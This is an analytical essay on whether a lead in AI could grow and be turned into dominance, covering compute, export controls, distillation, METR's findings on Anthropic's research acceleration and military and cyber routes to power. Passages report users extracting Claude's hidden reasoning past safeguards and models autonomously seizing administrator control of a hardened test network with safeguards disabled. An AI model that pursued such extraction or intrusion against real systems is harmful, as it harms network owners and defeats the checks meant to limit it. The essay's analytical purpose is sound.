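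Among these five companies, the largest user of compute has less than three times as much as the smallest. They can also rent compute from one another, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. An American developer that falls behind in compute can make up the difference if it has the money and the owners are willing to rent.

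The difference between countries is much larger. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power and China less than 10%, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when measured by electrical power, which is higher than its share of computing power because less efficient chips use more power for the same work. Counts of the hardware shipped to China omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so these companies have had better access than the percentages suggest.

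### Export controls and rented chips

The inequality is partly a result of American policy. Since 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship H100 chips to China. Chinese developers have got around the controls by smuggling chips and using hardware in other countries over the internet, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

Under a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, overseas data centres need a licence to rent Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. Operators that already do so have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

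Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to anonymous sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. One of them said the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule began only on November 19, so it can explain very little of why Z.ai missed its November date. The same source blamed part of the delay on American companies' better defences against distillation.

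Moonshot may have more to lose, because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign compute, and that capacity inside China could not replace it. In that case, the next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. This is a worst case, since the department may grant some licences and Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe.

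The delays would matter even if Moonshot's models stayed as good for their time as they are now. A lag grows until the next release, so a company that releases half as often is further behind on average.

Chinese companies make too few AI chips to replace Nvidia's, and their chips are much slower. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

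Some developers are adapting anyway. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on them. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term but leave China less vulnerable to them later.

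Scarce compute also gives Chinese developers a reason to use it more efficiently. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

### Hidden reasoning and defences against distillation

One way American companies can slow diffusion is to hide the reasoning that makes distillation so effective. Anthropic sends customers Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people had still found ways to make Claude reveal it, and that newer models therefore have stricter checks.

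On October 12, 2026, Anthropic said that its new measures had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had limited how reasoning can move between accounts, trained a classifier to block extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic also said that it had turned away significant revenue.

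These figures cover only the extraction that Anthropic can detect. They are also limited to reasoning, and a distiller can still learn something from ordinary answers. The reports of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are better evidence that the defences work, because their sources, though anonymous, are on the other side.

According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot began to distil from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get. A company can protect its own model, but it can't stop a follower from learning from a competitor's model that is nearly as good. Competition among the leading companies spreads capability faster, because a follower needs only one of them to have weak defences. A leader without close rivals could protect itself much better.

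The most complete defence against distillation is not to sell the model. While Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos Preview for selected partner organisations, outsiders could not buy access and had no easy way to distil it. The partners still benefited. Epoch AI reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. OpenAI nevertheless matched the model within about three months, while the open-weight developers took longer. This may be because withholding a model mainly hurts followers that depend on distillation, although OpenAI's greater compute could also explain the difference.

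Competition also helps capability spread by pushing companies to release their models. A company that withholds a model gives up income, and one with strong competitors may not be able to afford that for long. This pressure would be weaker if a company could earn more by using its best model internally than by selling it.

### How much of the followers' progress depends on the leaders

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the Chinese laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies said it had been going on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

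China rejected the charge. The foreign ministry credited the country's progress to "self-reliance", and the Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Several AI experts outside China also objected to the word "theft", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. But whether distillation is legal or common doesn't affect how much it helped, and the Ministry of Commerce's defence is hard to reconcile with the claim of self-reliance.

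A White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this and told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. A Moonshot employee replied to the adviser that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Two weeks is not enough time to train a new frontier model.

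The reply is a good one about pretraining. But post-training takes less time, Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June before temporarily withdrawing it, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models long before that. Moonshot's statement is also about the source of K3's gains, so it could be true even if the company distilled Claude on a large scale.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers do more than imitate. Kimi K3 took first place in web programming, ahead of every model it could have learned from. DeepSeek's published account of R1 gave other developers a working method that OpenAI had kept secret. However, Anthropic said the campaigns it detected in February targeted coding, software tool use and long tasks. Kimi models are strong in coding and much weaker in scientific research and hacking. This is consistent with their being best at skills learned from other models, but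 Moonshot may instead have concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should give it a lead of 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. Sixteen times is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute should add a little over three months to the lead.

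The difference between the expected and the actual lead could have causes other than distillation. Published methods and better engineering would also bring Chinese developers closer than their compute suggests, as would any smuggled chips the estimate missed. If the 13-month figure is right, six and a half months is therefore better read as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Even on the institute's figures, Chinese developers without distillation would be only about a year behind. Anthropic, which would gain from tighter controls, argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against both distillation and the evasion of export controls. The two estimates overlap, and both imply that Chinese developers stay as close as they do partly through channels that the American government and companies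 are now trying to close.

The coming year should provide better evidence. But if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of training data or of rented chips, since the two measures came within six weeks of each other.

### Why open weights do not equalise power

If two groups have the same model, the one that can run many more copies has more power. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.4, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten of them just to hold one copy. A group with 750 H100s, the threshold in the November rule, could load 75 copies. Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 would have been enough for more than 100,000 copies.

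Each copy can serve several users at once, but this is true for both groups, so the ratio stays the same. The group with more chips can also spend more computing time on each answer, which makes the answers better. For research, defending a country's computer networks or doing a large share of office work, the number of copies matters about as much as the quality of the model.

A few copies are enough for other purposes, such as breaking into one company's network, which takes a capable model and a modest budget. Open weights therefore do a lot to spread the ability to cause small-scale harm, but much less to help a weaker country match a stronger one. The multipolar argument depends on actors of comparable strength, which publishing weights alone does not create.

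### If the publishers stopped

The companies that publish their weights could stop doing so. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. A company that gives away its best model also makes it easier for others to sell access to it. Alibaba, long one of the main publishers of weights, kept those of its large Qwen 4 model private and sells access to the model.

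If every publisher of open-weight models stopped now, the existing models would stay available but become outdated. The best of them have trailed the most capable models by an average of four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure, and that lag would grow to about 16 months within a year. Start-ups, universities and smaller countries would then have to buy access from a few companies, which could raise prices or cut them off. A halt by Chinese companies alone would have a smaller effect, because American companies publish models too. On Artificial Analysis's index, Thinking Machines' small Inkling 2 Mini already equals Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, a model of the kind people run on their own machines.

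Competition among the leading developers would change much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't need anyone's published weights to keep up with one another, and Moonshot and DeepSeek would still have their own models. The Chinese developers would lose the chance to build on each other's designs, which would most hurt those with the least compute.

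## When a small lead grows instead of shrinking

Copying keeps followers close only if it keeps pace with the leaders' research. If AI speeds up that research but not copying, the gap in ability can grow even while the time lag stays the same. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that AI has begun to speed up research considerably, at least at Anthropic.

### The AI research feedback loop

In an AI research feedback loop, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A company's best model writes the code for experiments, runs them and helps interpret the results, so the researchers find a better training method sooner than they would have on their own. The company uses that method to train its next model, which is better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner still.

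The loop can also weaken. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose that a model with twice the ability gets through twice as much research per month, and that the first doubling of ability takes 12 months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next ones take 9 months, then 6.75, and so on. In theory, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. If every doubling needs three times as much instead, the next ones take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

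More generally, let A stand for ability. If research output is proportional to A^a, and the research needed to double ability again is proportional to A^b, then the percentage growth rate of ability is proportional to A^(a − b). When a is larger than b, this rate rises over time, so growth is superexponential. When a equals b, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When a is smaller than b, the rate falls.

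A shortage of compute makes *a* smaller, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If half of a project's time goes into writing code and half into waiting for experiments, a model that writes code instantly makes the project only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examined a similar limit at Anthropic, which had reported an eightfold increase in code. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only up to a point. An eightfold increase suggests that the bottleneck is not so strict, but the extra code may go into trying more ideas, few of them good, so progress may have grown less than eightfold.

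Compute also affects who benefits from the loop. If experiments are the bottleneck, American companies gain more from AI researchers than Chinese companies do, because they have more chips to run experiments on. The same bottleneck would also limit how fast the American companies can accelerate.

### What growth does to a lead

Under equal exponential growth, the leader and the follower improve by the same percentage each year. If the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8, the leader stays 1.25 times as far along, and the follower stays the same amount of time behind.

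Under superexponential growth the ratio changes. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting value and k is a constant. Davidson uses the equation to model the output of whole economies in which AI has automated both mental and physical work. In such economies, output can pay for more labour, which produces more output. The equation can also be a simple model of AI research. The growth rate at any moment is k times Y, so whoever is ahead grows faster.

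With k = 0.1 and the same starting values as before, the equation gives these results:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 2.5 |

The follower takes the same path as the leader, 2.5 time units later. It reaches 10 at time 11.5, long after the leader passed 100. Someone who measured only the lag would miss that the leader had become 26 times as strong as the follower.

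At time 10 the equation gives the leader an infinite value, which is impossible. Something has to slow the leader down first, such as a lack of chips or of further improvements to find. The follower reaches the same limit 2.5 time units later. The enormous ratio between them is therefore temporary, and it leads to dominance only if the leader can use it decisively before the follower catches up.

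Present measurements show a milder version of this effect. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months in the years up to early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

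If the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, the slower pace, it is 2^(4/7), or about 1.5, times that of a follower four months behind. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the faster pace, the ratio is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so the follower would manage about 18 hours at the slower pace and between 12 and 13 at the faster one. Growth is exponential at either pace, so moving from the slower to the faster raises the ratio once, and it keeps rising only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

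### Adding diffusion

These equations leave out copying. A simple model can show what copying changes. Let D be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so that D is zero when they are level. Then

dD/dt = (difference in growth rates) − sD

The difference in growth rates is how much faster the leader improves through its own research than the follower does through its own. The speed of catching up, s, is how quickly the follower absorbs what the leader already has. The follower gains more by copying when D is large, because there is more to copy.

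The gap settles where the two terms balance, at D = (difference in growth rates) / s. The table shows this gap for some hypothetical rates, all per year. With s = 2, copying alone would halve D in about four months.

| Case | Leader's research | Follower's research | s | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 months |
| Research doubles in speed for both | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 months |
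| Research and copying both double in speed | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 months |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 months |

If research becomes twice as fast for everyone but copying doesn't speed up, the follower stays four months behind while the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.7. If copying also becomes twice as fast, the ratio stays at 1.6 and the lag falls to two months. In this model, a constant lag while research accelerates is a sign that copying has not sped up.

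Measuring the lag also gives little warning when only the leader speeds up. The ratio more than doubles, but the lag grows by only one month. Existing estimates of the lag differ by several months, so a one-month change would be easy to miss.

In all of these cases the gap eventually stops growing, but it keeps widening if the leader's research continues to accelerate and s stays the same.

### How fast copying can go

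Much of the disagreement about decisive leads is over whether s will rise as much as the speed of research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that it would not. Spying depends partly on technology, which AI can speed up, but also on people who spend years working their way up inside a rival organisation. Kokotajlo expected spying to become more rewarding than ever, but he thought that if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, successful spying would increase by less, and the leader's advantage would grow.

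Others in the same discussion pointed out that stolen knowledge takes time to absorb. In the Industrial Revolution, 30 years was long enough for a follower to understand and reproduce what it had taken. If 30 years of progress happened in a few months, a thief with the leader's source code might still be learning to use it when the code went out of date. Someone replied that AI would also help the thief learn faster, which is plausible for code but less so for building data centres.

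The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Kokotajlo had overlooked money. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up income it could spend on developing more, and over time it falls behind in computing power. To outgrow everyone else combined, a single project would need a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano thought such a project would be a coalition of states. But he accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

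Kokotajlo replied that investors will pay for years of losses if the prize is big enough. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company, Google, kept funding it. This reply is weaker if AI makes the whole economy grow very fast, as Kokotajlo partly conceded, because a backer who is rich today could be poor by comparison three years later. But companies can sell the use of a product without revealing how it works, as Google has done with its search engine for decades.

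Events in 2026 partly support both Christiano and Kokotajlo. Selling access to a model leaks some of its ability through distillation. Followers can redirect thousands of accounts to a new model within a day, so this leak is not limited to human speed. Kokotajlo's argument fits slower channels better, such as hiring, spying and building data centres. A leader can also lower s by hiding its model's reasoning or keeping its best model off the market, although it then gives up the revenue that Christiano thought it would need.

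Davidson's view is closer to Christiano's. He finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a superexponential lead must keep growing. He notes that even the announcement of o1 helped others reproduce it. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and much manufacturing with advanced AI would take place in foreign factories, where others could learn from it. Trade also lets followers pool their strength. In Davidson's example, a United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. Forethought presents these conclusions as tentative. Davidson thinks a country or bloc with more than half of world output could still pull away if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop copying.

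In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during an extremely fast burst of AI research could be worth a million times as much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. That might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast. Davidson agreed that followers might then copy too slowly to keep up. He expected them to get equally good AI once the burst ended, whereas Kokotajlo thought the leader would be out of reach by then. They agree on the arithmetic, but much of their disagreement is about how long the burst would last and how quickly factories could make use of it.

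### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has the most direct evidence on whether the loop is speeding up. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and did about the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on compute, training methods and headcount, along with test results for unreleased models. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

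The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

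METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

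The 1.9 figure has weaknesses too. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the data. But METR does not seem to have been seeking a large number. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected much acceleration.

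It is unclear whether Anthropic's progress became steadily faster or made one big jump with the Mythos models. After a single jump, followers can narrow the gap again by copying what the leader found, but a faster pace keeps producing new things to copy. An online commenter replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). On that reading, part of Anthropic's gain is a one-off, but the remaining acceleration is large.

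Outsiders could hardly have seen this from released models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic may already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research by July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's view that the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

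METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or diminishing returns to new methods. It found no major obstacle. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, called the details commercially sensitive and said publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic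 knows something useful about the acceleration that its competitors don't, and is slowing its spread by keeping it secret.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR's time-horizon report covers public models from the whole industry. The new version has longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended ones.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and it never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put the leader's horizon at between 2.0 and 2.4 times that of a follower four months behind. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But such an error would affect leader and follower alike, so the ratio between them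 would change little.

Some people had expected progress to slow by now. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, considered whether the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration, because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning for much more than another year. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, so progress has not slowed yet.

The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This seriously limits the feedback loop, since someone has to decide which research is worth doing. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the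 answer at once, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the chart had implied. Real work is messier than a test, and models may need a long time to get good at it. If so, the loop will speed up more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Naam used little data from Anthropic, though, because the company has not published the same kind of detail.

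### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's third piece of evidence comes from OpenAI. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported its models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve famous mathematics problems about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the actual next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%.

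In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out its internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes most of the sevenfold speedup to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, so the figure doesn't show that AI made its research seven times faster. AI has, however, contributed useful design ideas to OpenAI's newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commenter gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI was catching up after it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. The earlier data fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,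 thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years OpenAI improved its models mostly through post-training, which the loss does not measure.

Broader measures of ability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from a note of December 5, that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Until someone confirms the hypothesis, the sevenfold figure is poor evidence of how fast OpenAI's lead over its followers is growing.

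### One company or all of them

A company that accelerated alone could pull away from everyone else. If all the leading companies accelerate together, they stay close to each other and mainly pull away from the followers that can't keep up.

Developers shared much of the recent acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four industry-wide measures. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. DeepSeek and Moonshot soon had reasoning models too.

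It is less clear whether other developers share Anthropic's more recent acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its acceleration is not real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so its scores may be the better guide to real progress.

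A third possibility is that Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors, but the public rankings give little support to this. If Anthropic had improved twice as fast as OpenAI and Google for a whole year, it should have a clear lead by now, yet its best public model is only a few points ahead. But the rankings leave out internal models, and METR examined those only at Anthropic. OpenAI's loss figures don't allow a comparison either, because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, other companies have not published comparable ones.

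Revenue could still widen the gap between the leading companies. It pays for the compute to train better models, which bring in more revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd found that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep this up, and its growth has since slowed.

When every company speeds up, those behind fall further behind unless copying speeds up too. At twice the old pace, a four-month lag contains eight months of progress by the old standard, and at 1.4 times the old pace it contains between five and six. The evidence is mixed on whether copying has kept up. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models has stayed close to four months, which would mean it has not, but Cloutier and colleagues found that open models catch up faster in each era.

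Followers can also take part in the feedback loop by renting a leader's model for their own research, as Alibaba did with Claude. But they can rent only what the leader sells. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twice as productive as they had been a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The polls behind this figure are weak evidence. But if the best internal models help research that much more than earlier ones, companies that have them will improve faster than companies that depend on renting.

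## Whether an AI lead could be turned into dominance

A country or company with far better AI than anyone else would still have to turn it into power over its rivals. Writers mostly discuss three ways of doing this: building weapons that can defeat a nuclear-armed state, disabling a rival through cyberattacks, and growing until the rest of the world no longer matters economically. These need leads of very different lengths, and rivals could foresee some of them years in advance.

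### Weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case that an AI lead could bring military dominance. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. In a 100-hour ground war, Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people, while the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 people.

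If AI produced ten years of military progress every year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. A lead of four months, roughly the distance between open-weight models and the frontier, would be worth a little over three years of progress. For four months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks a lead of months could be enough if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. The leader might then win with hacking, a limited number of drones that threaten enemy leaders, or new biological weapons, before it had built much else.

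Designing a weapon is also quicker than producing it in quantity. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories will build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He may eventually be right, but robotics has progressed more slowly than software, and a lead in AI could end before the factories are built.

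The Gulf War is a poor guide in another respect, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, military ability has to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or interfere with it. Second, the new weapons have to remove a nuclear power's ability to strike back. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons on the ground, and improved defences could shoot down whatever the enemy still managed to fire. As evidence that such defences could work, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. That means about three got through, which would be catastrophic if they carried nuclear warheads.

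The attacker would also need all of this to work on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A threatened country can build more launchers and decoys, for example, without matching the attacker's AI. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could find a way around every countermeasure. But a government only fairly sure of destroying the other side's weapons has good reason not to try, so deterrence can survive a large technological gap as long as some doubt remains.

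Winning a war also does not guarantee control over the loser. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. These wars are evidence that a leader in AI could not easily impose its values on China. They are less relevant to whether it could stop China from developing AI, because that would require destroying or monitoring data centres and chip factories but not governing the population.

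### Cyberattacks

A leader could use cyberattacks much sooner than new weapons. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the most recent evidence of what models can do. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. It is much better protected than AISI's earlier test, "The Last Ones", and its designers left no deliberate way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the research section without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

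The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team was watching it. The test therefore can't show whether a model could stay hidden from people who are looking for it, or keep its access once they start disconnecting machines and changing passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

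The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. But the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the network may have been better protected than many real company networks.

To disable a state with cyberattacks, an attacker would have to enter many networks, including military ones without an internet connection. It would have to stay hidden in all of them until the attack, then prevent repairs long enough to gain a lasting advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars that involved the leading cyber powers. That record predates models like Astra, so it is weak evidence of what such models could do, but an attacker using them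 would still have to stay hidden.

A lead in hacking may also be short. AISI expects open-weight models could have similar abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, although many organisations are slow to install the fixes. A leader would therefore probably get more from cyberattacks by combining them with something else. It could disrupt a rival's military command during an armed attack, or quietly damage the rival's AI projects to make its own lead last longer.

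### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The economic route requires no attack. Davidson asks in his essay for Forethought whether a country could come to produce nearly everything in the world without breaking international rules. To do so, the country would have to produce more than half of world output and stop its technology from spreading.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output today. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The estimate makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's grows eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, since multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a coalition would meet the first condition without that rise.

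Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that output everywhere falls by two-thirds when trade stops. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and with economies doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. Threatening to cut off trade might even be enough to win it favourable terms.

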